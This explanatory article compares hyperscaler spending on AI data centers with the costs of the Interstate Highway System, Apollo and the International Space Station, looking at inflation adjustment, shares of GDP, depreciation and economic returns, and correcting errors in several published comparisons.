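# Comparing AI Spending with the Interstate Highway System, Apollo and the International Space Station

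## The projects being compared and how they were paid for

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips, with the power and cooling equipment they need, where companies train and run AI models. Since 2025, journalists, researchers and companies have tried to convey the scale of spending on these buildings by comparing it with spending on well-known American projects. They usually choose the Interstate Highway System, which Congress launched in 1956; the Apollo program, which put astronauts on the moon between 1969 and 1972; and the International Space Station (ISS), which has housed crews since 2000.

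In February 2026, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, more money will be spent on AI* (2026), the Wall Street Journal compared AI spending with earlier projects as a share of GDP, meaning a year's spending divided by the value of everything the economy produced that year. It concluded that the $670 billion that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent company) planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 was a larger share than the country had spent on the railroad expansion of the 1850s, Apollo or the Interstates. For a project that ran for many years, adding the yearly shares gives a cumulative GDP share, so 1% a year for five years makes 5%.

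Other versions of the claim count different spending. An earlier Journal article, excerpted in The Week's *Supersized*, said that tech firms had "committed" more to AI data centers in three years than the whole Interstate system cost over four decades. In 2026, TechRadar added the ISS and the Manhattan Project to the comparison and used a Reuters figure of nearly $1.6 trillion that investors had put into AI since 2013. So "AI spending" can mean one year's plans at four firms, three years of promises across an industry, or more than a decade of investment of every kind. Each of the older projects also has several totals.

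### The Interstate Highway System

Federal road engineers proposed a national network of toll-free express highways in 1939. They had considered toll roads first but rejected them because tolls on most stretches would not have repaid the bonds. In economic terms, the private return (what an investment earns its owner) was too low, so the case for building had to rest on the social return (what the investment is worth to everyone, including the owner). According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate Frequently Asked Questions*, Congress authorized a 40,000-mile system in 1944 but set aside no special money for it, and the states made little progress until President Eisenhower signed the Federal-Aid Highway Act on June 29, 1956.

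Eisenhower had personal reasons to care about roads. Clark recounts in *Connecting and opening up the nation through infrastructure investment* that as a young officer in 1919 he joined an army convoy that took 62 days to drive from Washington to San Francisco, and that he saw the German autobahns in 1945. By the 1950s freight traffic was also outgrowing the existing highways. Safety was another main purpose of the program, and its official name, the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways, also mentioned defense.

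Eisenhower also insisted that the roads add nothing to the national debt. His administration first proposed a federal corporation that would borrow the money and repay it from the gasoline tax. Congress rejected that plan and chose to pay for the roads from current revenue. Taxes on fuel and other charges on motorists went into a new Highway Trust Fund, which covered 90% of the cost (up to 95% in western states with large tracts of untaxed public land). The states paid the rest, built the roads and own them. Each state paid its contractors and then claimed back the federal share. If the fund ran short, the law required the government to shrink the program to fit, so tax receipts limited the pace of construction.

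In 1955 and 1956, Congress thought it was debating a ten-year, $27 billion program. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Golden Fleece* explains why that figure was unreliable from the start. Engineers had estimated the cost of only 37,700 miles, at 1954 prices, and had assumed that most rural stretches would follow existing roads. A presidential committee then added $4 billion for city routes, while noting that this would not meet the full need there. The 1956 Act raised the limit to 41,000 miles, and later laws raised it to 43,000.

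The last official estimate of the total, made in 1991, was $128.9 billion, of which the federal government was to pay $114.3 billion. These figures are in nominal dollars, the amounts paid at the time, not adjusted for inflation. They count a 1958 dollar the same as a 1988 dollar, although the 1958 dollar bought far more road. To give a total that is meaningful today, writers use inflation-adjusted dollars, which restate past amounts in the prices of a specified later year. Clark's figure, for example, is about $700 billion in 2025 dollars.

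The cost tables in the Federal Highway Administration's *Part III* allow a rough estimate of how much of the growth in cost came from inflation and how much from building a bigger, better road. The projected cost rose by about $79 billion between the 1965 and 1991 estimates. Higher unit prices for the same work account for 52% of that increase, more expensive land for another 10%, and changes to roadway design for 8.5%. Cost overruns on construction contracts account for only about 3%, which is hard to reconcile with Senator William Proxmire's 1981 charge of "mismanagement and waste" in the program.

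The familiar $129 billion figure is also incomplete. It covers the 42,795 miles that Congress allowed under the construction program, while the full system now runs to 46,876 miles. It excludes the cost of turnpikes that the system absorbed, roads that states later added with other funds, and maintenance, which is mostly the states' job. About 1,800 miles of toll roads already belonged to the system in 1957, according to *How Many Interstate Programs Were There?* (Weiss, 2008). The $129 billion was estimated from data through the end of 1989, when the government had committed $111.4 billion and about $12.9 billion of work remained.

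The Interstate System was supposed to take ten years to build but took about forty. Weiss reports that 29,335 miles were open to drivers by 1970 and 41,120 by 1980. The pace then fell sharply, with about 1,350 miles added in the 1990s. Congress authorized the last construction money for fiscal year 1996. The program therefore has no single end date, but 1991 and 1996 are both defensible choices.

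### Apollo and the International Space Station

Apollo is the simplest of the three to account for, because one agency ran it and one government paid for it. President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to fund a moon landing by the end of the decade, chiefly to overtake the Soviet Union in space. Congress paid for it from general federal revenue through NASA's annual budget, with no dedicated tax. The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, puts the cost at $25.8 billion in nominal dollars between 1960 and 1973. That figure covers rockets, spacecraft, ground facilities and flight operations, but not the robotic probes that scouted the lunar surface or Project Gemini, the two-person flights on which astronauts practiced docking and spacewalks. Including those brings the total to about $28 billion.

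No single budget covers the ISS. The space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada each pay for their own modules and settle much of what they owe one another by barter. In a 2014 audit, NASA's inspector general counted almost $75 billion of American spending, including about $44 billion on construction and program costs through 2013 and about $31 billion on the 37 Space Shuttle flights that carried up parts and crews. Leaving out the Shuttle flights lowers the American total by about two-fifths. NASA still spends roughly $3 billion a year or more to operate and supply the station, so any total needs to state which years and which agencies it covers.

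### AI data centers

Most figures for AI spending cover only capital expenditure (capex), the money a firm spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. They exclude running costs such as electricity and salaries. The Interstate estimate is also close to a capex figure, but the Apollo and ISS totals include both capital and running costs.

The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Smaller cloud companies, AI developers and others own the rest, and their spending isn't included in hyperscaler totals. Many of those totals also leave out Oracle.

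| Year | Four firms (without Oracle) | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | at most about $175 billion |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | at most about $280 billion |
| 2025 | $359 billion | about $450 billion |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (October guidance) | about $750 billion (February estimate) |

Only some of these numbers were published directly, and the rest are calculated from published figures. The $359 billion is Bloomberg's count, as reported in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). The 2024 figure for four firms is calculated from Fitzgerald's statement in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that their spending of just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 equaled 84% of their spending in all of 2024. The earlier figures for five firms are calculated from *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, in which Chalfin and Pugh (2026) expected spending to rise 67% to $750 billion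 in 2026, the third straight year of at least 60% growth. Because 60% is a minimum, the figures for 2023 and 2024 are ceilings.

The two columns are not directly comparable, partly because of Oracle and partly because companies define capex differently. Epoch AI found that Alphabet and Oracle report only cash they have paid out. Microsoft adds equipment it has received but not yet paid for, as well as new finance leases, which are long-term rentals accounted for much like purchases. Meta adds only its repayments on finance leases. When Epoch AI applied one definition to all five firms' filings, capex grew by 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025.

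Figures for planned spending are even less exact. In the same week of February 2026, Axios put the four firms' plans at $650 billion, *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) put them at $630 billion, and the Journal put them at $670 billion. Alphabet and Meta had announced only ranges, and Fitzgerald had to estimate Microsoft's figure. By October the plans exceeded all three totals. Amazon now expected to spend about $220 billion over the year, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The four had already spent more than $515 billion in nine months. Amazon and Alphabet both told investors to expect clearly higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

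Some of this money goes to things other than AI. Amazon's capex also pays for its retail business, and Fitzgerald attributes $51 billion of the nearly $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to its cloud arm, AWS. Epoch AI notes that the companies do not publish how much of their cloud spending goes to AI. The Journal's $670 billion for "AI infrastructure" is therefore best read as four companies' combined capex, most of which now goes to AI.

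Alphabet gives the clearest view of what the money buys. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. These lifetimes determine annual depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years before it wears out or becomes obsolete. If a firm buys $6 billion of servers and writes them off evenly over six years, it spends the cash at once, but its profit falls by only $1 billion a year. A company can therefore report healthy profits while it runs short of cash.

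Some of the build-out does not appear in capex in the year it happens. Electricity from the grid, for example, is a running cost. Meta has arranged to own only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will rent the facilities from 2028 and 2029. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and a further $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not yet begun. Some of these commitments are for energy and inventory, and adding them to capex would count some of the money twice, once when Alphabet commits it and again when Alphabet spends it.

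Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for nearly everything from the cash their existing businesses bring in. Epoch AI calculated that this operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year across the five firms and cash capex by about 70%, so capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. On those trends Alphabet's capex would do so early in 2027 and Meta's later that year, but both reached that point sooner. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was minus $9.1 billion, and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion, against plus $10.6 billion a year earlier, as Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and a European fine and a large inventory bill reduced Alphabet's figure. But over twelve months the combined free cash flow of the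 four largest firms fell by 70%, to $62 billion.

The hyperscalers can cover the gap with savings, borrowing or new shares. By June 2026 the five had raised $255 billion from bonds and share issues, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026), and Meta plans a new class of non-voting stock for January 2027, partly to fund investment. Congress tied Interstate spending to the fuel tax and let the schedule slip, whereas the hyperscalers are seeking the money to keep to theirs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that spreading the capex over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in".

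S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (September 2026) counts $1.1 trillion of capital expenditure by the five hyperscalers over the past five years and expects another $5.3 trillion by 2030. The first figure must cover spending only through the end of 2025, since spending from January 2024 through September 2026 alone would exceed it. The second is a consensus of financial analysts' forecasts, and no company has committed to it. S&P Global does not think the financing is yet as fragile as it was in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. The main risk it sees is that the firms will move from cash to debt before the investments have proved profitable.

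## How to compare costs in dollars, years and shares of GDP

On April 17, 2026, the researcher Fin Moorhouse published two charts comparing AI data centers with the older projects. One adds up spending in inflation-adjusted dollars: $930 billion on data centers in 6 years, $620 billion on the Interstates in 37 years, $257 billion on Apollo and $150 billion on the ISS. The other adds up yearly shares of GDP, which puts the Interstates ahead of data centers, 9.0 to 3.3. The charts can both be right because they measure spending differently. Calculating such figures from the original costs takes four steps: deciding what to count, restating it in one year's prices, choosing between a total and a yearly rate, and dividing by GDP.

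### Fixing what to count

Moorhouse's $150 billion for the ISS is about twice the American spending that NASA's inspector general counted through 2013, so it must include other countries' spending, later years, inflation or some mix of these. The American share alone is the right figure for measuring how much the United States spent on a big project.

The Interstates and the data centers are easier to compare, because both totals consist mostly of construction and equipment. The Federal Highway Administration divides the Interstate cost into construction (82.4%), land (13.1%) and preliminary engineering (4.5%), with a small further amount for administration and research. The data center total depends mainly on whether it includes only data centers or everything the hyperscalers buy. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* uses the broader count, and its yearly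 figures add up to about $1.2 trillion for 2020 through 2025. Moorhouse's total, also for six years, is $930 billion.

### Putting the amounts in one year's prices

Published totals for the Interstates all start from nearly the same original costs, but most range from about $500 billion to $640 billion, while Clark's is about $700 billion in 2025 dollars.

The inflation-adjusted cost depends heavily on when the government spent the money. If it had spent the whole $128.9 billion in 1964, the total would be about $1.3 trillion in 2025 consumer prices, compared with about $300 billion if it had spent it all in 1991. The spending actually stretched over more than three decades, so the only sound method is to adjust each year's amount separately and then add the results.

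The base year (the year whose prices the writer uses) matters almost as much. WhatItCosts, a consumer website and not a strong source, gives $500 billion in 2008 dollars. Consumer prices rose by about half between 2008 and 2025, so the same sum is about $750 billion in 2025 dollars. In 2021 dollars it is about $630 billion. Nearly the whole range from $500 billion to $640 billion could therefore be a single estimate expressed in different years' dollars.

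The adjusted total also depends on the price index. The Consumer Price Index (CPI) tracks what households buy, and it rose a little more than tenfold from 1964 to 2025. The GDP price index covers everything the economy produces, and it rose less than eightfold. Adjusting the same 1964 road bill with the CPI therefore gives a total at least a quarter higher than adjusting it with the GDP price index. Some writers also count only the federal share, which lowers the result by 11%. An adjusted total is of little use unless its author names the base year and the index.

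Neither index measures how much road the money bought. Brooks and Liscow (2019) found that the inflation-adjusted cost per mile of Interstate more than tripled from the 1960s to the 1980s, with the rise beginning in the early 1970s. A mile built in the 1980s therefore adds more than three times as much to an adjusted total as a mile built in the 1960s. The total measures what taxpayers gave up, but it would be a poor guide to the size of the network.

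Epoch AI points out that real investment in computers has grown faster than the dollar amounts because chips and servers keep improving, while real investment in the buildings has grown more slowly than the dollar amounts because construction costs have risen. But computer hardware has recently become more expensive too. Joseph Politano, an economics writer, reports in Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026) that computer memory prices more than tripled in a year and that computer prices were rising at the second-fastest pace on record. Some of the growth in spending in 2026 therefore comes from higher prices.

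The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives the wrong price year for Apollo's cost. A table of past projects on its page about AI compute spending lists the cost as $257 billion in 2026 prices, but the figure comes from the Planetary Society, which converted $25.8 billion of nominal spending into 2020 dollars. Consumer prices rose by more than a quarter between 2020 and 2026, so a simple correction would raise the figure to about $325 billion.

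But the Planetary Society used NASA's own cost index, which has risen faster than consumer prices. Adjusting the original $25.8 billion by the CPI gives about $260 billion in 2026 prices, almost exactly the wiki's figure. The wiki's figure is mislabeled, but by coincidence it can still be compared with other CPI-adjusted amounts.

### Totals and yearly rates

Long projects look larger when compared by total cost than by cost per year. Moorhouse's figure of $620 billion for the Interstates over 37 years is about $17 billion a year, while $930 billion for data centers over 6 years is $155 billion a year. Data center spending is therefore about nine times Interstate spending per year, but 1.5 times as large in total.

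The Longterm Wiki's column of annual rates can't be used to rank the four projects it covers, because it mixes adjusted and nominal dollars. The rates for the Interstates and Apollo are adjusted for inflation, but those for the railroads and the telecom boom of the late 1990s are not. Consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so the telecom boom appears at little more than half its inflation-adjusted size. The error is far larger for the railroads, because prices are roughly 25 times what they were in 1870.

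The choice of start and end dates also changes the yearly average. Ending the Interstate count in 1980, when most of the system was open, would leave out the slow final years and raise the average. Starting the AI count in 2020 includes three years before the boom, which raises the total but lowers the average.

### Dividing by GDP

Inflation-adjusted dollars don't account for the growth of the economy. A country with four times the output can spend four times as much while using the same share of that output. Shares of GDP account for this growth, and they need no price index because a year's spending and GDP are measured in the same dollars, so inflation cancels out.

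Over long periods, adjusting for inflation and comparing shares of GDP can give very different results. In a table of the peak years of American projects, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz puts US military spending in 1944 at $1.15 trillion in 2025 dollars. The same share of the 2025 economy would be $11.5 trillion. His railroad figure for 1870 is $18 billion, about a fortieth of what the largest cloud companies plan to spend in 2026, but that spending was 6% of GDP at the time.

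Federal transportation spending in recent decades far exceeds the level of the Interstate years in inflation-adjusted dollars, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *The 70-Year Trend in Federal Infrastructure Spending*. But as a share of GDP, it peaked in fiscal year 1964.

Moorhouse's data give three different answers to the question of whether AI is bigger than the Interstates:

- In total adjusted dollars, AI is 1.5 times the Interstates ($930 billion against $620 billion).
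- In cumulative GDP share, AI is 0.37 times the Interstates (3.3 against 9.0).
- In average yearly share, AI is 2.3 times the Interstates (0.55% against 0.24%).

Anyone who knows how much the economy grew and how long each project took can convert one answer into another. Dividing the Interstates' $620 billion by 9.0% gives $6.9 trillion, roughly the size, in adjusted dollars, of the economy that paid for them. Dividing the data centers' $930 billion by 3.3% gives $28 trillion, an economy about 4.1 times as large. The data centers cost 1.5 times as much as the Interstates in dollars, so their total share of GDP is 1.5 divided by 4.1, or 0.37 times the Interstates' share. The Interstates also took about 6.2 times as long (37 years against 6), so the data centers' average share per year is 0.37 multiplied by 6.2, or 2.3 times the Interstates' average.

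Total dollars show which project used more purchasing power. Cumulative share of GDP shows how much of its output the country gave up over the whole project, and average share shows how much it gave up per year while the project lasted. The yearly share is the right measure for testing claims that the AI build-out is unusually intense. Whether the country has sacrificed more for AI than for its highways depends on the cumulative share, and on Moorhouse's figures it had not as of April 2026.

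Spending in 2026 is quickly changing these comparisons. Vanguard puts the hyperscalers' capex for the year at $777 billion, which is about 2.4% of a US GDP of roughly $32 trillion. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extends the earlier trend and reaches a similar figure, $770 billion. The table below compares Moorhouse's figures with ones calculated from Vanguard's yearly amounts for 2020 through 2026. Numbers in brackets are multiples of the Interstate figure.

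| Measure | Interstates (Moorhouse) | Data centers, 6 years (Moorhouse) | All hyperscaler capex, 2020–2026 (from Vanguard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, adjusted dollars | $620 billion | $930 billion (1.5) | about $2.1 trillion (3.4) |
| Cumulative GDP share | 9.0 | 3.3 (0.37) | about 6.8 (0.75) |
| Average yearly share | 0.24% | 0.55% (2.3) | about 0.97% (4.0) |

The last column overstates the growth since April because it counts all capex, not just data centers. Still, more than a third of its cumulative share comes from 2026. Analysts' forecasts cited by Vanguard reach about $1.1 trillion for 2027, or about 3.3% of GDP. If the companies spend that much, their cumulative share since 2020 will pass the Interstates' 9.0 before the end of 2027. Counting only from 2023, when the AI boom began, lowers the cumulative share through 2026 from 6.8 to about 5.2 and raises the yearly average from 0.97%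 to 1.3%.

### The Interstates' peak year

An average doesn't show how high spending rose in the biggest years, so some writers compare peaks instead. Tunguz's table does this in 2025 dollars, adjusted using the CPI. It puts the Interstates' peak at $142 billion in 1964, or 2.0% of GDP, compared with 1.6% for AI infrastructure.

The Interstate figure, a peak of 2.0% of GDP, looks doubtful. It would mean that almost a quarter of Moorhouse's 37-year total was spent in a single year. It would also have required federal spending of about 1.8% of GDP on the Interstates, since the federal government paid about 90% of the cost. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Public spending on infrastructure has been falling* shows that all federal spending on transportation and water infrastructure came to 0.91% of GDP in 1964.

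The error appears to come from a line in the Federal Highway Administration's *Funding for Highways, All Units of Government, 1921-1995* (1997). In 1964, federal, state and local governments together spent $13.727 billion on roads of every kind. That was 2.0% of GDP, or about $142 billion in 2025 dollars when converted with the CPI, and both figures match Tunguz's.

Only $8.2 billion of that money went to building and improving roads, including $1.6 billion for locally administered ones. Maintenance and traffic services took $3.1 billion. The rest paid for administration, research, highway police, safety programs and debt. The debt payments included $752 million to repay bonds, so the total counts some roads twice, once when a state built them with borrowed money and again when it repaid the bonds.

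Public spending on all highways peaked at almost 2% of GDP in 1959, according to Congressional Budget Office figures reported in Transport Topics' *CBO Tracks Decline in Infrastructure Investment*. So 2% is a fair figure for total American government spending on roads around 1960, but it is several times too high for the Interstates alone.

The highway statistics don't list Interstate spending separately, but they can be used to set an upper limit on it. The Highway Trust Fund paid out $3.593 billion for all federally aided roads in 1964 and $3.963 billion in 1965, a little over 0.5% of GDP each year. The share was about the same in 1960 and lower in the other years through 1972. This agrees with the Eno Center for Transportation, which puts the peak of federal transportation grants at just over half a percent of GDP. If all the money had gone to the Interstates, adding the states' 10% share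 would bring the peak to about 0.6% of GDP. Some of it went to other federally aided roads, so the true peak was lower, probably between 0.4% and 0.5%.

With that correction, the Interstates fall well below AI in Tunguz's ranking, and below the telecom boom (1.2%) and the Manhattan Project (0.9%). Tunguz's AI figure of $500 billion for 2024 is too large, since the five hyperscalers spent at most about $280 billion that year. Even $280 billion was nearly 1% of GDP, so AI would still rank above the Interstates. The Apollo figure of $59 billion for 1966 is also too large, because it equals about $5.9 billion in 1966 dollars, which was NASA's entire budget.

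### Why AI's share of GDP ranges from 0.8% to 3.5%

Interstate spending peaked at 0.6% of GDP or less. For AI spending in early 2026, the main estimates run from 0.8% to 3.5% of GDP, and almost all of the spread comes from what each one counts. The columnist Justin Fox (2025) also found many different ways to measure the boom in *The AI Spending Boom Is Huge But Not Unprecedented*.

At the low end, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that AI-related investment was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter. The estimate counts data center construction, computing hardware and networking equipment, but only what companies install in the United States. Investment in all computing infrastructure, AI or otherwise, was about 1.5% of GDP, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022.

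No official statistic separates AI servers from other computers, so Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP to the present and attributed everything above the trend to AI. This estimate would be too high if ordinary office computing has grown faster than its old trend, or too low if companies have cut other computer purchases to pay for AI. Official data on networking equipment were too broad to use, so Epoch AI estimated that part from market research and assumed that 70% of it was in the United States.

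Dividing the capex of large American companies by American GDP gives about 2%. The $670 billion that four firms planned in February is 2.1% of GDP, and their October guidance of $720–740 billion is about 2.3%. But that capex covers more than AI, and the companies build all over the world. If 70% of it is spent in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes for networking equipment, the February figure falls to about 1.5%. Timing explains part of the remaining gap with Epoch AI's estimate, because the companies' plans cover a whole year of fast growth and Epoch AI measured only the first quarter.

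Politano's 3.5% is larger because it includes software. The total in Apricitas is more than $1 trillion a year, made up of about $42 billion for data center buildings, $270 billion for computers and $750 billion for software. Without software, it would be about 1% of GDP, close to Epoch AI's estimate. Politano notes that a growing part of software investment involves AI, but the official category covers all kinds of business software, so 3.5% is best treated as an upper limit.

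Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* reports construction spending of just over $2.4 billion a month in January 2026, an annual rate of about 0.1% of GDP. This is a tiny part of spending in the AI boom because it excludes servers, where most of the money goes.

Another approach is to measure how much investment has risen since a boom began, which excludes what companies would have spent on computers anyway. In a Vanguard chart, AI investment had risen by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP by some point between three and four years into the boom, a steeper rise than in most of the four earlier investment booms on the chart.

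Epoch AI's figure is the fairest of these to compare with the Interstates, because it covers physical investment inside the United States. By that measure, AI spending in early 2026 was 0.8% of GDP, already above the Interstates' peak share, but by less than the factor of nearly four based on worldwide capex.

None of these percentages measures how much AI adds to American output. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and then subtract imports. If a company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, and GDP does not change. Most of the computers in American data centers are imported, mainly from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. After subtracting imports, Apricitas found that AI investment contributed only 0.3 percentage points of the economy's 4.4% annualized growth.

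The Interstates' share of GDP needs a smaller correction of the same kind. About 13% of the money went to buying land, and GDP excludes sales of existing land because no one produced it that year. Most of the rest paid for construction work in the United States, so a dollar spent on the highways added more to American GDP in the year it was spent than a dollar spent on imported servers does.

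## How to compare what the money bought

Two projects can cost the same and leave a country with very different assets ten years later. Suppose the hyperscalers spend $700 billion in one year, roughly their plans for 2026, with 60% going to servers that last five years and 40% to buildings and networks that last twenty. If the companies write off these costs evenly, the servers lose $84 billion of value a year and the buildings and networks lose $14 billion, a total of $98 billion. The Interstates, which cost $620 billion by Moorhouse's figure, lose about $12 billion a year if written off over fifty years. One year of AI purchases therefore loses value about eight times as fast as the whole highway system. After five years, the AI purchases would keep 30% of their original value and the highways 90%.

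### How long the assets last

The $98 billion figure depends mostly on how long the servers are assumed to last. In the table, the assumed life stays at twenty years for buildings and networks and fifty years for highways.

| Server life | Yearly loss on $700 billion of AI capex | Multiple of the Interstates' $12.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $154 billion | 12.4 |
| 4 years | $119 billion | 9.6 |
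| 5 years | $98 billion | 7.9 |
| 6 years | $84 billion | 6.8 |
| 8 years | $67 billion | 5.4 |

Even if servers lasted eight years and highways only thirty, the AI purchases would lose value more than three times as fast. Fifty years is a reasonable life for a road. In *Roads to Prosperity*, Fernald (1997) assumed that roads lose 1.98% of their remaining value each year, almost the same as the 2% in the example.

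The evidence on servers is less settled, because companies choose the server lifetimes they use in their accounts. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects these choices from company filings. Microsoft and Alphabet moved from four years to six in their 2023 accounts, and Meta reached 5.5 years in 2025. Amazon went from three years to six in stages, then cut the lifetime of some equipment back to five in 2025 because AI technology was advancing faster. The longer lifetimes reduce the four firms' reported depreciation by more than $10 billion a year, but they don't change what the firms spend or how long a chip works.

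Wachter and Wachter assume that all AI capital lasts four years, so it depreciates by 25% a year, though they note estimates that AI chips running near full capacity last only two to three years. They also test a slower rate of 15% a year, which assumes that a third of the money goes to facilities that last twenty years and two-thirds to equipment that lasts five. On $700 billion of purchases, the first-year loss would be $175 billion at the faster rate and $105 billion at the slower one, so the $98 billion in the example is on the low side.

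The companies have not yet deducted much of this cost from their profits. S&P Global found that capex relative to depreciation has passed its earlier peaks, including its dot-com peak. Depreciation will catch up as new equipment enters service, even if the companies stop increasing their spending.

One reply is that when a data center's chips wear out, the owner still has the building and the power supply, and can install better chips. This is an advantage where a new grid connection takes years to get, but the facility and grid connections account for only about a third of the cost. A cost breakdown that Wachter and Wachter cite puts a gigawatt of capacity at about $11 billion for the facility, $2 billion for grid connections and $28 billion for computing equipment.

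Old chips can also keep earning money after newer ones appear. A chip that draws one kilowatt around the clock uses about $1,140 of electricity a year at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. A replacement that did the same work with half the power would save only $570 a year, which is seldom enough to justify buying it. But if the site has no spare power, a working chip's economic life is shorter, because a newer chip could do twice as much work with the same electricity.

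The trained models are harder to value. Some of the chips' depreciation during training is part of the cost of making a model. The model is a file, so it doesn't wear out, but its commercial value can fall within months if a competitor releases a better one. Anyone who counts models as lasting assets has to depreciate them too, probably faster than the buildings.

Short lifetimes matter most if demand arrives late. American railroads grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and had shrunk to roughly 93,000 by 2020. Wachter and Wachter point out that the track was abandoned decades after the boom, when cars and the Interstates took over. A railroad built too early could wait for customers, but a chip that loses 25% of its value a year will have lost more than half of it after three years.

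### What the Interstates returned

It is hard to measure what highways added to the economy because governments build roads where they expect growth and can afford more roads when the economy is doing well. A simple correlation between roads and productivity could therefore reflect growth leading to road building.

Fernald dealt with this by comparing industries. If roads raise productivity, industries that use many vehicles should gain more from them than industries that use few. If prosperity merely leads governments to build roads, there is no reason for the vehicle-heavy industries to pull ahead. Using data on 29 industries from 1953 to 1989, Fernald measured each industry's reliance on roads by the share of its income that paid for the use of vehicles, which averaged 1.6%. In simplified form, the estimated relationship is:

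*industry's productivity growth minus the average = φ × (industry's vehicle share minus the average share) × growth in roads*

The estimate of φ was about 22. Multiplying it by the average vehicle share gives 0.35, so a 1% increase in the stock of roads raised output by about 0.35%. The stock grew by 4% a year before 1973 and 1% a year afterward. On this estimate, roads contributed 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the earlier period and 0.4 in the later one. That 1.0-point drop accounts for most of the 1.3-point slowdown in American productivity growth after 1973.

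Oil prices also jumped in 1973, which could have hurt the same vehicle-heavy industries. Fernald added a variable for oil prices, and the results changed little. A bigger problem is that the estimate implies a return of more than 130% a year, so every extra dollar of road would add more than a dollar to GDP annually. To bring the return down to a normal level, the country would have needed about ten times as many roads.

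Fernald argues that building the first road network was extraordinarily productive, but building a second would not be. When Fernald let the estimate differ after 1973, when most of the Interstate System was complete, the data no longer ruled out a zero return on additional roads. They didn't rule out a normal return either, because road growth varied too little in those years for a precise estimate. So the boom years produced a large one-time gain in productivity, and their returns are a poor guide to the return on new roads. The study covers all roads, so it can't isolate the Interstates' share.

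M. Ishaq Nadiri and Theofanis Mamuneas found a similar pattern using a different method. They estimated how highway capital affected costs and demand in 35 industries, using Federal Highway Administration data from 1950 to 1991, then combined the industries' gains into one social rate of return. It fell from 35% in the 1950s and 1960s to about 10% in the 1980s, according to the Federal Highway Administration, which sponsored the work. They measured costs for a given level of output, which avoids the simplest problem, that growing industries need more roads. But anything else that lowered costs while the network grew could still inflate the result. The 10% figure is consistent with a Congressional Budget Office survey, cited by Fernald, that put returns on new urban highways at 10–20%.

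Other economists estimate how much poorer the country would be without the Interstates. They model trade between places, then lengthen the journeys that now use Interstates. Treb Allen and Costas Arkolakis put the loss at 1.1–1.4% of welfare in 2014. Taylor Jaworski, Carl Kitchens and Sergey Nigai later put it at nearly 4% of GDP, using a model that includes foreign trade. This method doesn't rely on where growth happened in the past, but it depends on how the model represents trade and assumes that nobody would have built other roads instead. Even 1.1% of today's economy is about $350 billion a year, more than half of what the system cost in Moorhouse's adjusted dollars.

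These figures leave out much of what highways did to cities. Nathaniel Baum-Snow estimated in 2007 that each new highway through a central city reduced its population by about 18%. To avoid confusing the effects of highways with the reasons they were built, he used a 1947 plan designed to link distant cities rather than serve commuters. He estimated that without the Interstates, the total population of central cities would have grown by about 8% between 1950 and 1990 instead of falling by 17%. Many families gained larger homes in the suburbs, but cities lost tax revenue.

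The US Department of Transportation estimates that construction also displaced more than 475,000 households, or over a million people, in the program's first two decades, many of them in Black neighborhoods. Payments for land went to property owners, and the productivity studies subtract nothing for broken-up neighborhoods, noise or pollution. A full social return would subtract these harms from the industry figures and add the value of the time that private drivers saved.

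### What Apollo and the space station returned

NASA gave contracts to places that already had the right skills and might have grown anyway, so simply comparing places with and without NASA money could overstate the agency's effect. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies a space program needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find the counties and industries that already specialized in those technologies. The rivalry with the Soviet Union brought these places money for reasons that had little to do with their other prospects, so the researchers could compare their growth with that of other places and industries between 1947 and 1992.

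The American Economic Association's interview *Technological spillovers* (2025) reports that the industries favored by NASA spending grew by 35–50%. Other industries in the same counties, and neighboring counties, showed no measurable gain. Firms grew larger but not more productive, and the effects were not much bigger by the early 1990s. Each dollar of NASA spending raised output by about 30 cents, which Florida State University's *FSU Researcher Provides New Insight Into Economic Outcomes* compares with 60–80 cents for government spending in general.

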